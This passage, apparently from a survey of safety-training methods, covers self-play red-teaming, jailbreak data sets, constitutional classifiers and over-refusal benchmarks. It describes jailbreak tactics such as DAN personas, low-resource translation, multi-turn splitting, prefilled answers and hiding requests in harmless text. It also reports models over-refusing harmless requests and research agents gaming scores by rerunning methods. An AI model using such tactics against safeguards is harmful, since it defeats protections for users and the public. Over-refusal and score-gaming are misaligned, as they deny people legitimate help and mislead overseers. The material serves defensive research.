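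$$a' = a - \eta d, \qquad d' = d + \eta a, \qquad a'^2 + d'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(a^2 + d^2)$$

Each step moves the two numbers slightly further from the equilibrium, so they spiral outwards around it. The equivalent for language models would be an attacker that switches from role play to misspelling once the defender has learned to handle role play, then switches back once training on misspelled requests has made the defender forget how to handle role play.

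Diao and colleagues found no such forgetting, though they ran only three rounds. Their last attacker beat all three earlier defenders more than 92% of the time, and their last defender resisted nearly all of the first attacker's requests.

### One model in both roles

MART and SEAS keep both models fixed between rounds while collecting a large batch of attacks. Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, updates after every small batch and uses a single model for both roles, with different instructions for each. It starts from 26,000 seed requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each group, and the defender sees the rest unchanged. The attacker has to make harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious, and it loses reward if a rewrite makes a harmful request harmless or a harmless one harmful.

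The main reward has one part for whether the reply is harmful and another for whether the defender was right to refuse or answer. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
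| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point and one that handles every request correctly averages 2, which removes the incentive to refuse everything. But a safe partial answer to a harmful request gets no points, so this reward discourages the partial answers that OpenAI now trains its models to give.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the same defender on fixed attacks. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that already had some safety training. WildJailbreak is a large collection of synthetic jailbreaks, and DAN is a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. The last column shows how often a judge prefers the model's ordinary answers to those of a strong reference model, as a measure of their quality.

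| Training | Success of WildJailbreak attacks | Success of DAN attacks | Safe XSTest questions answered | Ordinary answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and a retain set | 50.5% | 10.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and a retain set | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

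Without the retain set, self-play clearly beat fixed attacks. The retain set consisted of 30,000 of the original model's own answers to ordinary and harmless requests. Adding it restored the quality that both kinds of training had destroyed, but reduced robustness somewhat. Self-play then had no advantage on DAN. Its remaining lead was largest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seed requests, so that test resembled the training data.

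Over-refusal depended on the model. On harmless WildJailbreak requests written to look harmful, the share answered fell from 99.2% to 96.9% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and from 98.4% to 93.6% for Llama-3.1-8B with the full method, which lets the model reason privately before it replies. A Llama trained by self-play without that reasoning answered only 52.8%. The full method also included the retain set, so private reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

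Training the attacker against a defender that was also learning made its attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, because a tactic stops working once the defender resists it, as in Yun and colleagues' method. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

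The trained defenders were still far from secure. An automated attacker that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation succeeded on 66% of its goals against the trained 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%, and on 80% against the 7-billion-parameter model, down from 88%.

### An attacker with a head start

At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, kept the attacker and defender as separate models and updated them in turn, ten steps at a time. In their method, AdvGRPO, a model makes several attempts at the same goal, and training compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with score $r$ gets the training signal

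$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If every attempt gets the same score, the signal is zero.

If the attacker is so weak that all its attacks fail, the defender gets a perfect score every time and has nothing to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started without preparation, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting poor attacks is easier than inventing good ones. They therefore trained the attacker on its own first. WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender succeeded 21.8% of the time with this step and 32.1% without it, although the three runs without it varied widely.

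Training an attacker works better than just removing its refusals. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction erased succeeded on 14.1% of one set of goals against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, while a trained attacker of similar size succeeded on 72.5%.

To discourage blanket refusal, Bullwinkel and colleagues mixed harmless requests into the defender's training and rewarded helpful answers to them. They compared the results with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, another method that trains two models against each other. All the defenders started as Qwen2.5-7B:

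| Method | Success of WildJailbreak attacks | Success of DAN attacks | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

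AdvGame produced the most robust defender, but that defender refused almost a fifth of the safe XSTest questions. AdvGRPO largely avoided this problem on XSTest. Training with its larger attacker produced a safer defender than training with its smaller one, but the safer defender refused more than twice as many harmless WildJailbreak requests. Most of this increase in refusals did not show up on XSTest.

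The Self-RedTeam figures may be unreliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues took them from the AdvGame paper, which reported 82.8% compliance on XSTest for Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues had reported 96% for a defender built from the same base model. This 13-point gap between two measurements of one method is larger than many of the differences between methods, so a small lead in this table is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

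AdvGRPO's attacker also collapsed onto a few ways of framing its requests, even though the defender kept changing. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to fix this by encouraging less predictable word choices, but the dominant strategy persisted. They suspect this lack of variety is why the defenders remained weak against DAN, whose style the attacker seldom used.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run self-play on a far larger scale, mostly for a different task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, getting a model to follow instructions it ought to ignore. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. In a direct injection, a message in the conversation tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's instruction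 to keep a PIN secret. The paper's main results are about injections, and resisting planted instructions is a different skill from refusing a user's harmful request.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained against a group of earlier OpenAI models. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each exercise ran as follows:

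1. A program chose a defender, a task for it, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a goal such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on the defender through a software tool, saw what the defender did and revised the draft. It then submitted a final version.
3. Programs and model judges checked that the attack used only what a real outsider could control. An attack that broke the rules earned nothing.
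4. The defender resumed its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

The requirement to finish the task matters, because a defender that stopped working whenever it met something odd would otherwise score well.

In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that trained alongside the defender with two fixed attackers, one of which could try out its attacks first. Defenders that faced the attacker that kept training improved fastest and ended up most robust. That attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the two were making progress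 rather than cycling through the same strategies.

In self-play against a single defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that broke one often failed on another.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a test in a replica of a public red-teaming contest. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. None of the scenarios came from GPT-Red's training. Some of its lead came from being able to try attacks on the defender before submitting one. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without this practice and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

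OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker versions for several earlier releases, so the attacker and defender were also trained alternately from one release to the next. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

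The 0.05% is the least informative of these figures because GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks. For a harder test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training some datasets and all agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. On these tests GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, though grading errors account for some of the failures. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.

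OpenAI also tested general capabilities and ran tasks designed to detect over-refusal. It reports that capabilities were unaffected and attributes the gains to better resistance rather than to refusing legitimate requests. It gives no over-refusal rates, so readers cannot compare its results with the XSTest figures for the smaller models.

### From injections to refusals

GPT-Red had some training on refusal jailbreaks. It tried to steer a conversation towards forbidden help, and a judge scored how close the reply came to the most harmful answer possible. One filter rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation or a similar change, since the reply would give the user nothing new. Another rejected conversations that no real user would plausibly have. But Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on these jailbreaks than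 on injections, and the robustness results they report for GPT-5.6 are for injections.

The training lessons should carry over to refusals. An attacker that keeps learning supplies better training data than a frozen one, and Liu and colleagues found the same for refusals in much smaller models. Training against several defenders should also help, since AdvGRPO's attacker, which faced only one defender during joint training, collapsed as OpenAI's early single-defender attackers had. Letting the attacker rehearse and rejecting invalid attacks should carry over too, because neither depends on the type of attack.

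The size of the improvement and its apparently low cost need to be tested separately for refusals. With an indirect injection, the model can largely decide how to treat an instruction by where it came from. A command hidden in a web page has no authority, so the model should ignore it even if it is harmless. With refusals, the harmful request and its harmless look-alike both come from the user, and the model has to refuse one and answer the other. A program can often check whether a secret PIN leaked, but deciding whether a chemistry question is harmful takes a judge and a policy, and both can be wrong on borderline questions.

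A fair test for refusals would train a new attacker against the finished defender and measure how often the attacks succeed. It would also count how many harmless requests resembling the new attacks the defender refuses.

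## Rewriting and synthesising requests from a seed set

In data augmentation, a developer rewrites existing requests in ways that should leave the correct response unchanged, then trains on the results without testing which ones the current model gets wrong. This takes much less compute than self-play, which has to test every new attack on the defender, and other developers can reuse the data on other models. However, the model may already handle many of the new requests.

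Let $y(x)$ be the correct treatment of a seed request $x$, either refusing or answering, and let $t$ be a rewriting operation. A developer who augments the seed set assumes that $y(t(x)) = y(x)$, and so can copy the seed's label instead of judging each new request. With ten operations, used alone or two different ones in a row, each seed has 100 variants, so 1,000 seeds yield 100,000. Longer chains are more likely to change the correct label. If each operation preserves the label 95% of the time, a chain of two preserves it 90% of the time and a chain of five 77%.

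### The basic operations

Paraphrasing changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning. Language models usually write the paraphrases, though some researchers use diffusion models, which refine a whole text at once. A paraphrase can drift so far from the original meaning that the original request's label no longer fits. In one of Anthropic's bug bounties, testers got some of their best scores by replacing the name of a poison with a vague everyday term, and it's debatable whether a question reworded like that is still harmful.

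Aziz and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests about half as often in languages with little training text. By translating a request and its refusal into one of these languages, such as Swahili, a developer gets an example that the model may well fail, at almost no cost.

Some rewrites change the format by putting the request inside, for example, a half-finished program, a table or a story. Others change the persona that the model or the user adopts, often through the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation.

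Splitting spreads a request over several turns of conversation. A language model can write a template for the conversation, and further calls to the model fill it in. Each turn may be harmless by itself, so the label has to apply to the whole conversation.

Developers can check whether a rewritten request has kept its meaning by comparing a model's answers to the original and the rewrite. For the test set in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model without refusal training answer both, and discarded the rewrite if the two answers had too little in common.

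### Combining tactics from real conversations

Developers who invent their own rewriting operations will miss tricks that users have already found. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, collects those tricks from two public sets of chat logs. The researchers started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept about 16,850 requests that drew harmful replies from a lightly trained model. They read about 200 of these and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then reduced every request in the full set to its plain core and listed the tactics used around it, including ones the researchers had not named.

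Merging near-duplicates left 5,688 tactics. Some users opened with a content warning, and others blamed the model in advance for not complying. The average request used about six tactics, compared with about two in a sample of Bianchi and colleagues' safety data.

The researchers used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, the data set that supplied seeds and tests for several of the self-play experiments. It has four parts:

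- 50,050 plain harmful requests, which GPT-4 wrote across 13 categories of risk.
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic.
- 82,728 adversarial harmful requests. A language model made these by rewriting the plain harmful ones with two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and filters removed any that had wandered off topic or lost their harm.
- 78,706 adversarial harmless requests, which look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. One uses code words and an imaginary scenario to ask why left-handed people might face discrimination at work.

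Each adversarial harmful request is paired with the refusal written for its plain version. The "harmful" labels are not always convincing. In one of the paper's sample harmful requests, the user asks the model to diagnose their symptoms, but many developers would want the model to discuss those symptoms.

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. Lower is better in every column:

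| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Success of DAN attacks | Success of WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Both plain parts | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
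| Both adversarial parts | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial harmful part | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

The model trained only on harmful requests resisted nearly every WildJailbreak attack, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests written in the same style, apparently because it had learned to refuse the style itself. A developer relying on XSTest would have missed this problem, because XSTest's plainly worded questions barely reveal it.

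Adding the harmless requests also cut the success rate of the DAN jailbreak from 36.7% to 14.0%. The same happened with the adversarial data alone, where the rate fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model that has to answer half of the convoluted requests it sees must learn to find the question inside them, and that skill carries over to jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style.

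The 1.7% figure makes the result look better than it is, because the test attacks came from the same generator as the training data. The 14.0% on DAN is a better guide, because DAN did not come from that generator.

These models also needed far more data than Bianchi and colleagues' did. In a smaller mixture with 150,000 ordinary instructions, 2,000 WildJailbreak examples helped a lot, but the model needed up to 60,000 to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless requests correctly. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse plain harmful requests, but it needs many more to learn to refuse disguised ones.

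### Generating both sides from written rules

WildJailbreak starts from requests, but a developer can start earlier, with a written policy. Anthropic has published the fullest account of such a pipeline. The pipeline trains separate classifiers that monitor the conversation and can block it, and leaves the answering model unchanged. Before building it, Sharma and colleagues tried fine-tuning the model on successful attacks, but what the model learned didn't reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code.

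Their target was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a field. The version of the system with the most complete results covers chemical weapons. It works as follows:

1. The developers write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out harmful and harmless kinds of content. Purifying restricted chemicals is on the harmful list and explaining school chemistry is on the harmless one. So is counterfeiting money, because this classifier's job is chemical weapons and nothing else.
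2. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. A program multiplies the examples by paraphrasing and translating them, changing the system prompt, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these operations.
4. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and predicts, at each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

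Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and running costs rose by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic, so most of the work between the two versions went into reducing false alarms.

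Human attackers did better than the synthetic attacks. Anthropic put the system online for a week and invited the public to break it. After five days without a full success, four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The harmless rules helped the classifier catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues removed the synthetic data generated from those rules but kept the pool of ordinary requests, robustness fell by more than 40%. This is probably because they set the classifier's threshold to keep false alarms below a fixed limit. Suppose a classifier gives school chemistry questions scores of up to 0.6. The threshold must then be above 0.6, so an attack that scores 0.5 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the scores of those questions to at most 0.1, the threshold can drop to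 0.2 and the classifier catches the same attack.

Harmless examples can also be too close to the classification boundary. Sharma and colleagues also used a language model to invent new attacks and harmless requests, but they left this data out of the chemical weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless requests resembled the harmful categories so closely that they added noise. They advise other developers to keep harmless examples away from the boundary. This advice can be reconciled with the case for near-boundary examples if the noise came from wrong labels. Röttger and colleagues wrote their contrasting pairs by hand and knew which side of the boundary each question was on. A language model generating examples near the boundary will often produce some on the wrong side, and the copied labels are then wrong where they most influence the classifier.

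The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are written for experts. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The average of 0.38% across all users is therefore a poor guide to how the system handles a working chemist's questions.

Anthropic's successor system kept the same kind of synthetic data but changed the classifiers' inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers got past the old system by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts. The final system screens all traffic with a probe,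 a small classifier that reads the model's activations and needs little compute, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

That system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, it adds about 1% to running costs, and 1,700 hours of human attacks found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Most of the reported gain came from changes to the architecture, so it isn't evidence that better training data helps. Anthropic lists better data among its next steps, including examples meant to teach the classifier the exact boundary between harmful and harmless content.

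### From one observed attack to a thousand

Anthropic's rules define what is harmful in advance, so they can't describe a jailbreak that nobody has thought of yet. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) accept that some attacks will succeed and ask how quickly a developer can fix the vulnerability afterwards.

"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" studied six jailbreak strategies and assumed that the developer had seen one successful example of each. A language model read the example, summarised its strategy and wrote about 1,000 new attacks in the same style for other harmful goals. The researchers fine-tuned an input classifier on these attacks and on ordinary requests, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on variants, such as Morse code where the original attack used a simpler cipher. The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of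 more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the variants.

To isolate the effect of rewriting, the researchers compared training on 1,000 variants per strategy with training on an equally large set that only repeated the observed attacks. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after training on the repeated attacks and about 1.3% of the time after training on the variants, so the improvement came from variety rather than the amount of data.

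The amount of rewriting mattered more than the quality of the rewriter. Replacing the weakest rewriting model with the strongest lowered the attack success rate by roughly 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. The type of defense also mattered. Text-matching patterns that a language model wrote from the same data worked well against the observed strategies but much less well against the variants.

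Refusals of ordinary requests hardly rose, but the test favoured the classifier because its ordinary requests came from the same source as those in the training data, a collection of real conversations called WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier had partly adapted to that source. They also point out that rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges. Patching the classifier the next day is too late if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster.

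### Changing the answers

All of these methods vary the request. A developer can also vary the reply, which addresses a weakness that new requests may leave untouched.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If the model gets past those tokens without refusing, its training does little to make it stop. This weakness is easy to exploit because some interfaces let a user write the start of the model's reply.

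Their remedy is the recovery example, which begins with part of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. If $x$ is the request, $h$ a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal, the model trains on

$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Ordinary refusal training is the case $k = 0$. The loss covers the refusal and leaves out the harmful opening, so the model learns to break off without learning to begin badly. One harmful answer yields many examples, because the developer can cut it at any point.

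The order of training may also affect how far into an answer a model continues to suppress harmful text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a staged version. The researchers measured how strongly each version suppressed successive tokens of 200 harmful answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged version also better resisted attacks that supply the start of the answer.

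Preference training needs a bad reply for every good one, but a model that already refuses well rarely writes one. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) gets the bad replies by attacking the model with a method called RAAI, which monitors the probability of typical refusal words as the model writes. When that probability rises, RAAI inserts a phrase that steers the model back towards answering. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of harmful replies from 2.15% to 61.04%, averaged over four sets of requests and four judges. Inserting the phrase at the start every time worked less well, because models sometimes shift towards refusal later in the reply.

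The model's ordinary refusal becomes the preferred reply and the forced answer becomes the rejected one. A safety classifier confirms that the first is safe and the second is not. Chae and colleagues then train with SimPO, a form of preference training with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{T}\log p(r \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T'}\log p(h \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $T$ and $T'$ are the lengths of the refusal $r$ and the harmful answer $h$, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings. Dividing by length matters because refusals are short. For example, a 10-token refusal might have a log-probability of −5 and a 200-token harmful answer −60. By these totals, the refusal is already far more likely, so the model has nothing to learn. Per token, the refusal scores −0.5 and the harmful answer −0.3, so the loss still pushes the model towards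 refusing.

Training on pairs from 2,000 harmful requests made two small models more robust and preserved their scores on general knowledge tests. Chae and colleagues left out Llama and Qwen because their existing safety training was strong enough to hide any benefit. All the requests were harmful, so the pairs contain no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and that the model should answer. Leaving out such requests caused the damage in the WildJailbreak comparison.

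### Agents that design the data

People chose the operations and the mixture in all of these pipelines. In 2026, researchers began letting AI agents make those choices. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that generates fine-tuning data to fix a given safety failure, such as jailbreaks that nest one task inside another.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents more freedom. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. They read the literature, proposed training methods, built the data and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not use test data or data from a stronger model, so most methods trained the target model on its own rewritten or filtered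 outputs.

The jailbreak agents worked on Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and had to defend it against three attacks at once: a meaningless suffix, a persona and a reworded request. The score for each attack is the share that training closes of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the three scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so they couldn't neglect any attack.

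The leading method also beat the untrained model on StrongREJECT, which uses a different family of jailbreaks that the agents never saw. The chosen method kept its gain on a larger model. The agents had settled on combining safety fine-tuning with direct edits to the refusal direction, and they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference training once preference training scored better. Across the ten failures, larger training sets did not improve scores. In a run that restricted either the training objective or the data, the objective made more difference.

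With the jailbreak method, the score for following precise instructions fell by roughly 10 points. This drop passed the check because the test was too small to distinguish it from noise. The check also covered general knowledge and mathematics, but not over-refusal.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. As Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, the comparison was uneven. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, mostly rerunning a method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

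In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It had to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and it could not use methods that increased over-refusal. Its best data set had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public sources. The model trained on it had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The true gap may be wider, because Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

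In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) ran a small test on refusals alone. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to restore refusals to a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B from which they had been removed. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote data, trained candidate models and scored them on 338 questions from XSTest and StrongREJECT. The winning data set had 1,098 conversations. In one, the user asks for a message telling a client that a repair is finished when nobody has started it. The model declines, then writes an honest update when the user asks for one instead.

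On 337 fresh questions, with three verdicts per question, the results were:

| Model | Harmful help given | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Google's release | 26 of 663 | 8 of 348 |
| Refusals stripped | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| Refusals restored by the agent | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

The restored model gave less harmful help than Google's own release but refused three times as many harmless requests. Skye and Eam had ruled out any candidate that raised such refusals by more than five points. The winning candidate stayed within that limit on the questions the agent could see but raised refusals by 7.2 points on the hidden ones, even though both sets came from the same two benchmarks.

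## Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

The usual way to correct an overcautious model, such as the one Skye and Eam's agent trained, is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, along with helpful answers. These requests are hard to write because they must sound harmful enough for the model to refuse them, and the more harmful a request sounds, the more likely it is to actually be harmful.

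### Contrast pairs written by hand

Many of the experiments so far measured over-refusal with XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand. It has 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke" for a soft drink. Others apply a violent word to a harmless target, place a crime inside a video game, or ask for a fictional character's private details. They also made minimal edits to the safe questions to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, each forming a contrast pair with its safe original.

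The unsafe half keeps a model from scoring well just by answering everything. In 2023, Mistral 7B refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also answered more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested. Llama 2 had the opposite problem. With the system prompt that Meta originally recommended, its 70-billion-parameter version refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part. When asked about killing time at an airport, it declined to promote harmful activities, then listed ways to pass the time.

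Refusal rates varied widely with the kind of resemblance. Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions that set violence in a safe context such as a game or a film, but only three of the 25 about public figures and places. GPT-4 refused 6.4% of all safe questions but 52% of those about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to lexical overfitting, meaning that a model reacts too strongly to particular words. Meta dropped the system prompt after this and other criticism, and without it Llama 2's outright refusals fell to 14%.

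XSTest has reliable labels but is small, and a developer who trains on its questions can no longer use them as an independent test.

### From 250 questions to 80,000

*OR-Bench* (2024) generates these requests automatically. A language model writes harmful seed requests in ten categories and rewrites each one into several requests that sound harmful but aren't. Other models then filter out any that are still harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* includes a version of the rewriting instructions, with the example of turning a question about breaking into a house into one from somebody who has lost their keys. *OR-Bench* counts a refusal as over-refusal whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible, so a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods should get an answer.

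The result is 80,000 requests, a harder subset of 1,319, and a set of harmful requests to detect models that answer everything. Most of the 80,000 are easy. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a random sample of them to eight models, which refused 6.2% on average, compared with 12.1% of XSTest's safe questions. To find the hard ones, a developer has to run the whole collection through several models and keep the requests they refuse.

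### Why harmful examples alone move the line too far

A harmful request also contains a good deal of harmless material. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse it may also associate refusal with creating videos, or with the words "can you help me". They call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

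To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet legally and retrieve them. They also made three rewordings of each stripped request, the loosest of which dropped most of the detail. They then trained an uncensored Llama 3 8B, a version modified to refuse very little, and measured how often it refused these harmless requests:

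| Training | Stripped requests refused | Loosest rewordings refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Harmful requests with refusals only | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary instructions | 71.4% | 45.4% |

When trained only on harmful examples, the model learned to refuse almost anything that resembled them. Adding ordinary instructions to the training data helped much more with the loose rewordings than with the stripped requests, which are closer to the harmful ones. A second model showed the same pattern in its activations, which were closer to those for the stripped requests when it refused an ordinary user question than when it answered one.

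Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured the pull towards refusal that Chen and colleagues describe. The spillover from training on a request $x$ to the first word of the reply to another request $x'$ grows with the size of

$$K(x', x) = J(x')\, J(x)^\top$$

where $J(x)$ holds the gradients of the model's scores for each possible first token. The researchers tracked $K$ during safety training with 25 harmful requests, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary ones. Between harmful requests and look-alikes it started high and hardly changed, so the spillover continued throughout. Early in training, the spillover reached even ordinary requests. The probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10%.

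Xue and colleagues correct this by training on the stripped requests, paired with helpful answers. They used 248 of these in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The method needs no search, because every harmful example in the training data yields its own look-alike.

### FalseReject's panel of models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues search for look-alikes that models already refuse. Their procedure divides the work among several language models:

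1. One model extracts the people, places, objects and ideas from a harmful request. It does this several times, and a vote selects the best list.
2. A generator uses the list to write a request that seems harmful but isn't.
3. A discriminator judges whether the request is really harmful and explains its verdict.
4. Four other models, with between 1 billion and 104 billion parameters, try to answer the request. It can go forward only if at least one of them refuses.
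5. An orchestrator checks that the request is harmless and sensitive enough to provoke a refusal. If it fails at this step or the previous one, the generator tries again with the feedback.

The starting list keeps the requests varied, since a model that writes requests without one tends to repeat itself. The fourth step keeps them difficult, although a request that only the 1-billion-parameter model refuses may be easy for the model a developer wants to train.

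The result is 15,000 training requests and 1,100 test requests across 44 topics. The eight models that refused 6.2% of the OR-Bench sample refused about 40% of the test requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 84% of the test requests, compared with 18% of those in XSTest.

Some of that difficulty comes from ambiguity. Human annotators chose test requests that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context. Many of these requests therefore have both a harmful and a harmless reading, and refusing them is a less obvious mistake than refusing to say where to buy a soft drink. The training answers separate the two readings and help with the harmless one.

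### EvoRefuse and the lower bound

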